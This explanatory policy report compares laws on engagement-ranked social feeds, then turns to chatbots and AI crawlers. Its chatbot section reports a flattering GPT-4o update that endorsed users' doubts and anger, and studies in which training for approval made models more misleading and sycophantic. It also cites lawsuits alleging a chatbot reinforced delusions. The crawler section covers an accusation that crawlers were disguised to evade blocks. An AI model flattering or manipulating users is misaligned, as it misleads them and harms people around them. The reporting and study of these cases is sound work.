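The New Mexico judge who restricted Meta's notifications did not restrict how it ranks posts, and said that legislatures should deal with features the whole industry uses. China, the European Union, New York and Australia have passed laws on how a platform may choose posts. The simplest such law for the invented platform would cap *w* at 6, but real laws are less direct, partly because legislators cannot see *w*.

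A rule can restrict a feed's objective, its inputs or its outcome. A rule on the objective limits what the ranking may maximise, such as time spent. A rule on inputs limits the information it may use, such as a user's viewing history. A rule on the outcome limits what people see or suffer, for instance by banning long runs of videos about dieting. A company can obey one kind of rule and still cause harm. For example, a feed that uses no personal data can still put the angriest posts first.

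| Law | Main limits on the feed | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 provisions | Objective: no models that induce addiction. Inputs: an off switch for personalisation | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fine of 100,000 yuan, or suspension | In force since March 2022 |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Outcome: reduce systemic risks. Inputs: one feed without profiling | European Commission, for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide revenue | Three preliminary findings against TikTok this year |
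| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Inputs: no personalised feed for minors without a parent's consent | State attorney general | $5,000 per violation | Starts 25 January 2027; industry lawsuit |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care | Outcome: reduce foreseeable harm. Inputs: a feed from followed accounts | eSafety regulator and courts | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Passed 25 November; starts in a year |

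### China's ban on inducing addiction

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms come closest to regulating what a feed may optimise. They forbid companies from setting up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. But they don't define addiction or ban companies from maximising time spent, so officials have to decide case by case when a popular feed has become addictive. Companies must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that record their interests.

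Companies whose services can sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In August 2022 it published short descriptions of 30 of them, from firms including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The descriptions were too general for an outsider to work out what any feed maximised.

The largest fine under the provisions is about $14,000, a trivial sum for a large platform. Chinese companies have more to fear from the state's other powers. In 2018 regulators permanently closed a popular ByteDance joke app, and the company's founder publicly apologised. There seems to be no public evaluation of whether the ban on addictive models has reduced compulsive use.

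The provisions also require companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy". They show that a government's power to forbid one objective can also be used to prescribe another.

### The EU's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those from recommender systems. The act lists effects on civic discourse and elections among these risks, so it covers polarisation more clearly than the other three laws do. Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one feed without profiling, but that feed need not be the default.

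The Commission has so far put more effort into compulsive use and mental health. In February it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommender system. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A finding on minors' accounts followed in July.

The latest finding, on 6 November, is about the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even if they are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere against engagement-based recommendation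 on a major platform. The officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

The Commission thinks the tools TikTok already had against repetition fail, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok can still contest the evidence. If it loses, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $11 billion if its parent company, ByteDance, made the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

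The case also exposes a weakness in letting companies assess their own risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok rated a broad category of engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main tool against repetition spaces out similar videos that break no rule, so the number of removals can't show whether the tool works. TikTok also doesn't say how many similar videos in a row it considers too many.

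As a remedy, the Commission has proposed that TikTok rank content by what users explicitly say they want instead of by signals such as how long they watch. This goes further than an outcome rule because it would restrict the ranking system's inputs and, in effect, replace its objective.

Such a change might reduce political hostility as a side effect, since the Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues preferred calmer tweets to the ones the algorithm picked. But the effect depends on which explicit signals the feed uses. A like is an explicit signal, and in the model by Germano and colleagues, giving likes more weight brings extreme posts to the top. If TikTok replaced watch time with likes, its feed could become more polarising. Asking users what they would like to see more of seems safer.

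### Two more European proposals

The Commission has proposed two further laws. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September, would forbid social media designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the examples in Article 9, which include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards for posting. The act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend posts to children. The word "solely" could make that provision very weak, because a company might comply by giving survey answers 1% of the weight in its ranking and engagement the other 99%.

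The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, contains nearly twenty new obligations. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission estimates that the Act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU.

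Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This objection nearly defeats the proposal as a remedy for harm to other people, because a voter who dislikes what feeds do to politics can change her own feed but not her neighbour's.

### New York restricts the data

New York's law applies to platforms for which an "addictive feed" is a significant portion of the service, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The term covers feeds personalised with information about the user or the device, though search results and posts from accounts the child follows can fall outside it. From 25 January 2027 a platform may not show a minor such a feed without a parent's verifiable consent, or send notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. without separate permission.

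This rule is fairly easy to check, because an inspector only has to learn which data go into the ranking. But the definition doesn't closely match the harm. It apparently excludes a nationwide list of the most provocative posts but covers a personalised feed that moves hostile posts down. Murphy's bill may have the same problem.

The law usefully puts the burden of proof on the platform, which must establish that someone is an adult before showing them a restricted feed without a parent's consent. It therefore loses engagement from every adult it fails to check. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, describes one such check, in which a company looks up where an email address has been used, for example with a mortgage lender. The platform still gains from a lenient check that lets children through. If each child counted as one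 violation, showing a restricted feed to 100,000 children would cost the platform up to $500 million.

NetChoice, the trade group also fighting the Illinois and Chicago taxes, sued to block New York's feed rules on 23 November. It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep their personalised feeds (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

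### Australia's switch and its ban

Australia's Digital Duty of Care passed on 25 November. To get the Greens' votes it needed in the Senate, the government gave individuals and groups the right to sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). Platforms must find and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from addictive design. They must also write a risk assessment each year and report major design changes that create new harms (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

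The most visible part is a choice of feed, which the government calls "My Feed, My Way". Platforms will have to notify users that they can set their default feed to show only posts from accounts they follow. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that this choice determines whose posts appear but not how the platform orders them. A platform could therefore offer a follow-only feed that still ranked posts by comments and shares. Much of the effect of Facebook's 2018 change was on posts from friends, so a follow-only feed would not have prevented it.

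Most experts would have preferred algorithmic recommendations to be off by default, with users able to opt in, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected that. The default probably matters a great deal. About a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using its chronological feed, which suggests that a large majority might stay with the recommended one. Switching may not make users less hostile, since chronological feeds had no measurable effect on affective polarisation.

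Australia also has the best evidence on limits aimed at users instead of feeds. Since December 2025 it has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. In the first prospective evaluation, published in *The BMJ* and reported by Tech Policy Press, 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, and a third had faced no age check. Some of their attention had begun to move to less regulated services.

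The Australian Government gives a much more flattering figure in *Press conference Canberra*, where it says platforms have removed or deactivated more than five million accounts. Both figures can be true. Five million is roughly twice the number of Australians aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or abandoned, and a child who loses one account can open another. The number of children still using the platforms is a better measure of whether the ban works.

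Popa-Wyatt concludes from the evaluation that bans fail because they regulate the people harmed and leave the ranking unchanged. Bans do leave the ranking unchanged, since a platform that removed every child could show everyone else the same feed. But three months is early to judge a ban, and if a third of children never faced an age check, much of the failure was due to poor enforcement, which would make a tax fail too.

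### How could an inspector find the objective?

The laws that restrict a feed's inputs or outcomes avoid the difficulty that no single line of code defines what the feed maximises. When someone opens an app, one program typically narrows millions of posts to perhaps a thousand. Several models then predict how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one, or to keep watching. A formula adds up the weighted predictions to score each post, and other programs remove repeats and insert advertisements.

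The weights in a feed's ranking formula can mislead an inspector. Suppose a comment has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1. If a typical post has a 1% chance of a comment and a 20% chance of a like, comments add 0.3 points to its score and likes add 0.2, so their contributions are much closer than their weights. The order of the feed depends on how much each contribution varies between posts, because adding the same amount to every post's score doesn't change the order.

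A harmful signal can also have a misleading name. If a law banned ranking by watch time, a company could instead rank by "predicted satisfaction", using a model trained on which users came back the next day. The feed would still be maximising a form of engagement, but an inspector would have to look at the training data to find out.

Better evidence comes from how a company chooses between versions of its feed. Platforms test changes on a small share of users before launching them. Suppose a company tested 100 changes in a year, 40 of which raised time spent and 60 of which lowered it. If it launched 38 of the 40 and only 2 of the 60, then time spent is its objective in practice, even if the formula doesn't mention it. Inspectors should look for documents like the Facebook memo which recorded that Mark Zuckerberg would not accept a "material tradeoff" with the company's engagement metric.

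An inspector with access to the software could also rerun the ranking on the same thousand posts with one signal removed. If removing watch time changes 15 of the top 20 posts, the feed depends heavily on it. The test covers only one screen of posts at one moment, so it can't show how months of such screens change what a user wants or what other people post. X published much of its ranking code in 2023, but outsiders couldn't run this test because X didn't publish the trained models or the data.

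Regulators need less access to a platform's systems to enforce an outcome rule. The Commission's investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official told journalists that they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The investigators keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass the tests.

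Experiments on users would reveal the most, but they raise an ethical problem, because a comparison that can show whether a safeguard works leaves some people without it. Martin mentions a Bloomberg report that TikTok internally reviewed a control group of about 10% of users, from whom it had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022, was in that group.

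### The same feed under a rule and under a tax

A cap of 6 and a tax of 4 gave the same result on the invented platform because the regulator had full information. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which one does better when the regulator has to guess.

Suppose officials still believe that the platform earns 10*w* − 0.5*w*², but the 10 is really either 8 or 12. If each unit of *w* does 4 of harm, the best *w* is then 4 or 8. A tax of 4 per unit leads the platform to the best *w* in both cases, because the platform knows its own profits and adjusts. A cap of 6 is too loose in the first case and too tight in the second, and society loses 2 either way.

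Suppose instead that there is no harm up to *w* = 4, and that each further increase in *w* does more harm than the last.

| Harm from a further unit of *w* | Society's loss under a tax of 4 | Society's loss under a cap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 at *w* = 4, 4 at *w* = 6, 8 at *w* = 8 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The cap now does better, because the taxed platform sometimes picks 8, where the damage is severe. If polarisation can push a country into violence, that is a reason to prefer a cap. But a single platform usually contributes only a small part of a country's hostility, so the harm from one more unit of its own *w* may be nearly constant, which favours the tax. The argument for a cap is stronger if all the large platforms are likely to raise *w* together.

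The tax also gives a company more reason to improve than a cap does. If engineers find a way to hold users with less provocation, so that the 10 in the profit formula becomes 8, a taxed platform lowers *w* from 6 to 4 to save money, while a capped platform stays at 6. Popa-Wyatt makes a similar complaint about the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, under which a company can obey every rule and still earn as much as before from any engagement the law allows.

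Whether rules deter companies also depends on the fines they expect to pay. Breaking the cap raises the invented platform's yearly profit by 8, from 42 to 50. If it has no costs, its revenue is also 50, and the EU's maximum fine of 6% would be only 3. But the EU counts worldwide revenue, so for a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, the fine could reach 24% of European revenue, or 12. A yearly fine of that size would outweigh the gain, but if the case takes three years, the company gains 24 before it pays 12. The Commission spent two and a half years building the tools for its TikTok investigation, and its findings are still preliminary. It can add daily penalties if a company ignores a final decision, so stalling before that decision is more attractive than defying it afterwards.

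A rule that everyone obeys raises no money, unlike a correctly set tax. The EU instead funds supervision by charging the largest platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit. For Meta the fee could be up to $30 million, which partly addresses Romer's worry that governments can't afford good engineers.

Broad duties are harder for a company to get around. The platform in the earlier example escaped a tax on *w* by sending more alarming notifications. It could not escape a duty to reduce harm that way, because the duty covers notifications, ranking and any feature the company adds later. But a broad duty also leaves the company unsure what it has to do. New York's definition is much clearer but much easier to get around.

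Taxing *w* would not clearly require less information than capping it, since a government would have to inspect *w* in either case.

### Courts, ministers and the choice of objective

In the United States both approaches face free speech claims. NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* says that courts have already overturned similar laws, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's similar law on addictive feeds stand while blocking its limit on showing like counts to minors. As with taxes, a rule that ignores what posts are about, such as New York's, probably has a better chance of surviving in court than one that tells a company to promote calmer politics. Rules also risk the trade retaliation that has met digital taxes. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital regulations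 as well as those with digital taxes.

Rules on what a feed may optimise also require someone to decide what a good feed is. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Australia's minister will have wide power to say which services must comply. The opposition calls the law a "digital duty of control", according to Cove in *Anthony Albanese social media laws spark clash*. That exaggerates the effect of offering a choice of feed, but the worry is fair when a rule sets the feed's objective. A minister who could require feeds to promote social harmony could easily come to regard criticism of the minister as disharmony. Taxing harmful views would also give officials this kind of power, but taxing revenue would not.

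Supporters of a tax can therefore argue that a company knows far better than any official how to make its feed less harmful, and that a charge on each unit of harm would give it a reason to keep looking for ways to do so. This argument is convincing where harm can be measured, but nobody has found a measure of polarisation that a company could not manipulate, and nobody knows how large the charge should be.

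Supporters of rules can answer that a government needs neither in order to forbid a practice that does little good. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues for clear, binding rules on design instead of further tinkering. The reranking experiments partly support this, since some changes slightly reduced hostility with little apparent drop in use. But they do not show which objective a law should require, and a legislature that chose one today would probably choose badly.

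A more modest rule would make each large platform give a small random group of adults a calmer ranking for a year and let outside researchers measure the result. Nobody would lose an existing safeguard. The regulator would learn how much hostility the normal ranking adds for users and how much the calmer one costs the company. It would need both numbers to set either a cap or a tax.

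## Chatbots trained or paid for engagement

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a company that trains one to please people isn't limited, as a feed is, to posts that somebody has already written. The harm is also harder to see, because normally only the user and the company see a chat, whereas journalists and rival politicians can object to a post that spreads widely.

### The flattering update of April 2025

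On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

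OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals and their weights serve the same purpose as the ranking objective in a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

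Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Facebook had made a similar choice in 2020, when it refused to give up measured engagement for a benefit that was harder to measure.

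When a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, those ratings affect other users, just as likes do when they count towards a ranking. Users who reward flattery change the answers everyone else gets, including people who would rather hear the truth.

It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the only detailed account is OpenAI's own early assessment. A thumbs-up measures approval of one answer rather than hours of use. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

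The episode ended without a tax or court order because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and complain. A subtler version that people enjoyed might have stayed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes voluntarily give up measured engagement, which is what a tax would be meant to make it do.

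### Training for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a language model purely to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

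Another model checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results for the second method, which usually had a higher win rate.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
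| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common for both models. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

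The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen alone, whose disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different models. For example, the 4.9-point gain in votes in the abstract comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it comes from Qwen.

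The simulated audience is a bigger limitation. When El and Zou replaced the personalities with demographic profiles, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average. They tested only one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That shows the training made them more appealing, but the test didn't measure whether people would have caught the false claims. Real customers can look things up and may punish a seller who lies to them.

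The figures also suggest that a company could remove the false messages and keep most of the benefit, provided that the checker found most of them. In sales, Llama gained 5.9 points while its misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 per hundred, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Even on social media, if each of Qwen's 3.1 extra false posts per hundred had turned a loss into a win, they would explain less than half of its gain.

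OpenAI already restricts some training of this kind. It rejected the researchers' attempt to train GPT-4o-mini through its service because the material concerned elections. The researchers found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Harm to the user and harm to others

Much of the harm blamed on chatbots falls on the user. In a lawsuit described by Fortune (2025), a 48-year-old man in Ontario says ChatGPT drew him into delusions that damaged his finances, reputation and mental health. This is an injury from an allegedly faulty product, and he can sue over it. Dependence is closer to an internality. In a four-week experiment that OpenAI and MIT researchers ran with 981 people, the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

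Other cases involve harm to people who were not part of the chat. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions a Connecticut suit alleging that AI caused delusions that led to a murder-suicide. If the claims are true, these are very serious externalities, but they are rare, and it is hard to know what the killers would have done without a chatbot.

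Better evidence of everyday harm to others comes from a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. This also harms the friend or spouse on the other side of the quarrel, while the company gains a more loyal user. The study measured intentions soon after the chat, not whether participants later apologised.

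The most relevant evidence for politics is a persuasion study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. Training a model to be persuasive raised its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Moloch's Bargain* found a similar pattern, but this study tested it with real people. A wrong belief about immigration or tax affects other citizens when the person who holds it votes.

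Persuasion can also do good. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that people who believed a conspiracy theory believed it about 20% less after a short conversation with GPT-4, and the effect lasted at least two months. A tax on all political chats would discourage helpful as well as harmful persuasion. There is much less evidence on whether ordinary chatbot use makes people more hostile to their political opponents, so a government taxing chatbots for polarisation would be guessing whether they increase or reduce it.

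### Four possible tax bases

Chatbot companies earn money from subscriptions, business customers and, increasingly, advertisements. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that the advertisements would be labelled and appear below the answers, that advertisers would not influence the answers, and that it did not optimise for time spent. Keeping advertisements out of the answers should prevent sponsors from paying for flattery, but longer use still creates more advertising space to sell.

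Suppose a programmer with a $20 subscription spends three hours having a chatbot fix her website, which takes 2 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Someone else, on the free plan, has a 20-minute chat that convinces him his brother is plotting against him. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts an average question and answer at 750 tokens, so a chat with 20 of them takes 15,000. Assume the chat earns the company 2 cents from advertisements. The tax rates below are also invented.

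| Tax | Programmer | Manipulative chat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of advertising revenue | Nothing | 1 cent |
| 10% of subscriptions | $2 a month | Nothing |
| 1 cent a minute after the first hour | $1.20 | Nothing |
| $1 per million tokens | $2 | 1.5 cents |

Only the advertising tax charges more for the manipulative chat, and it would charge the same one cent for 20 minutes of help with a recipe. As with feeds, taxing revenue may leave the product's design unchanged. Pushing companies towards subscriptions would not be enough either, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements when OpenAI released the flattering update. According to Benzinga, Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users encourages them to pay.

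The token tax does worst. It charges the programmer 133 times as much as the manipulative chat, although her session harms nobody else. A rate high enough to put a $2 tax on the chat would charge her about $267. The tax could also make answers worse by favouring short ones. Agreeing that the brother is a villain takes a dozen tokens, while asking what happened and suggesting other explanations might take 200.

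The token tax's main supporters designed it for a different purpose. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose it to replace revenue from wage taxes if AI takes over much of people's work. They would tax only tokens used for final consumption, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI. The programmer would then pay nothing if the website belonged to her employer, but a hobbyist would still pay far more than the man with the brother.

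Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a version that charges a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens. Users on a free plan are billed nothing, so the tax on the manipulative chat would also be zero unless the law assigned a value to unbilled tokens. The number of tokens also depends on the language and on how each company's software splits up text. Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, according to the AI Daily Brief's summary of David Friedman's reply to a token tax proposed by Mark Cuban. A flat tax would therefore charge a Mandarin speaker two or three times as much for the same conversation.

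A quota on computation has the same weakness. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for the computing that AI models use, mainly to save energy and help smaller firms compete. Their cap might do both, but a company could meet it and still manipulate users, because manipulative answers can be short and need little computing.

Faivre and Cen suggest something closer to a tax on harm, with a lower rate for systems that do well on a public safety test. Flattery would be easier to test for in a chatbot than polarisation is to audit in a feed. An inspector could send every chatbot the same thousand descriptions of quarrels, half of them written by the person in the wrong, and count how often each chatbot sides with the user. Faivre and Cen accept that companies would have a reason to train their models to recognise the test, so the questions would have to change often. The test would also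 miss flattery that develops over months as a chatbot stores more information about its user.

A tax is the wrong response to some harms. Faivre and Cen argue that putting a price on discrimination or the loss of privacy implies that some amount of it is acceptable. The objection applies even more strongly to coaching someone towards suicide, which a government should forbid.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

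Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Later that month, eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that a coalition of states had demanded records on ChatGPT's advertising, its flattery and how it keeps users engaged. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection law.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and keep them talking, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They want penalties, damages and orders to change the product. Some also make a demand that has little to do with engagement. They want a court to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values,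 according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replies that it has already built in parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is far less than on most social media, but an average can hide heavy use by some. If one teenager in 20 spent two hours a day and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

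OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update could help either side. It shows that the company released a flattering model despite testers' doubts, because users liked it, but also that it hadn't intended the flattery and withdrew the update within days.

The states have an easier case than K.G.M. had against Meta in one respect, because Section 230 covers only other people's posts and ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. TNW (2026) says that courts have already rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, though that may overstate how settled the law is. Otherwise, the usual conditions for liability still apply. A murder victim's family can sue, but someone whose sister stopped speaking to her after a flattering chat with a chatbot may not know about the chat and will probably never sue.

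OpenAI also says that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position helps OpenAI as a defendant, but the point is fair. According to the suits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so if rules bound only OpenAI, users who missed the flattery could switch to a competitor. Meta took a similar position in August, after an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state bound it to new protections for children. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

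### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, which makes smaller injuries worth taking to court. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but the legislature removed this requirement, the only one aimed at engagement.

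China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. The rules would bar providers from designing chatbots to create emotional dependence or replace human contact, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Both countries' reminders would come too late for most harmful chats, including the 20-minute one about the brother.

A ban on bad design goals would not have covered the GPT-4o update either, since flattery was nobody's stated goal. It came from combining training signals that had each looked useful on their own. A ban on training with users' ratings would have removed one likely cause, but it would also have discarded useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A requirement to test for flattery before each release and publish the results would let companies choose their own signals.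 OpenAI says it now runs such tests, so the requirement should add little to its costs.

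## AI agents that crowd shared resources: access fees and submission limits

When an AI agent downloads a web page or submits a paper, it takes up server capacity or reviewing time that other people need, which economists call congestion. This harm is much easier to measure than flattery or political hostility, because websites can count requests and conferences can count papers without using a classifier to work out how much each user adds to the load. Some websites have begun to charge AI companies for access, while conferences have mostly limited how many papers each person may submit.

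### What a crawler costs a website

A crawler is a program that copies web pages, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that downloads of images, videos and other files from Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, used 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024. AI crawlers caused the increase and could slow Wikipedia down for readers.

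A crawler's visit also tends to cost more than a reader's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres, which can answer most human requests cheaply. Crawlers also visit pages that almost nobody reads, so more of their requests go to a main data centre. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests, so a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive.

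The marginal damage of a crawl depends on when it happens and which page it requests. When Pope Leo XIV was elected in May 2025, editors updated the article about him so often that cached copies kept going out of date, just as readers rushed to see it. An ideal charge would rise at such times and be higher for obscure pages.

### Charging by the page

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of the web, began testing a simpler charge in July 2025. Its *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that lets a site owner admit a crawler free, block it or charge it a fixed amount per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a "payment required" error code and the price. If it accepts the price, it gets the page and Cloudflare passes the money to the site owner.

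Pay per crawl removes much of the bargaining cost that Coase worried about. Publishers and AI platforms signed more than 50 major licensing deals in a year, according to Cloudflare figures reported by IT Brief, but a local newspaper can't easily negotiate with every AI company. With pay per crawl, it only has to set a price.

Even a low price could cut a lot of waste. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, reports that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A crawler that makes a million requests a month to a site charging a tenth of a cent per request would pay $1,000, and could save about $500 by first finding out which pages have changed. Cloudflare is now testing a signal that would give crawlers this information.

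EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* lists Condé Nast, TIME and the Associated Press among the publishers that signed up early. But Cloudflare does not seem to have published how many crawlers pay, or how much. There is also no sign of an overall fall in automated traffic. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network by early June 2026, according to PPC Land, though a small trial could hardly have changed that figure.

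Cloudflare is already moving from fees for crawling to fees for use. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might copy a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or copy it repeatedly and never use it. In the new experiments, AI search companies pay publishers when the publishers' content appears in results. This is a better way to pay writers, but it does less to reduce congestion, because a company that copied a page a thousand times and never used it would pay nothing, even though the site had to serve every request.

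Operators can also evade a charge by disguising their crawlers as human visitors. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising some of its crawlers as an ordinary Chrome browser to get around blocks that sites had placed on it. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic. An access fee makes disguise more profitable, and a site that blocks every suspicious visitor will turn away some human readers.

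### Limits on AI-written papers

Research papers pose a similar problem, because AI has made them much faster to write but people still have to judge them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will limit each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. The machine-learning conference ICLR set its limit at 20. It also limits each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. The online archive arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, now accepts at most two papers a month from each submitter.

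| Venue | Limit | Submissions before | Submissions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | 5 per author | About 800 | 1,665 |
| ICLR | 20 per author; 1 without a qualified reviewer | 20,000 | 60,000 |
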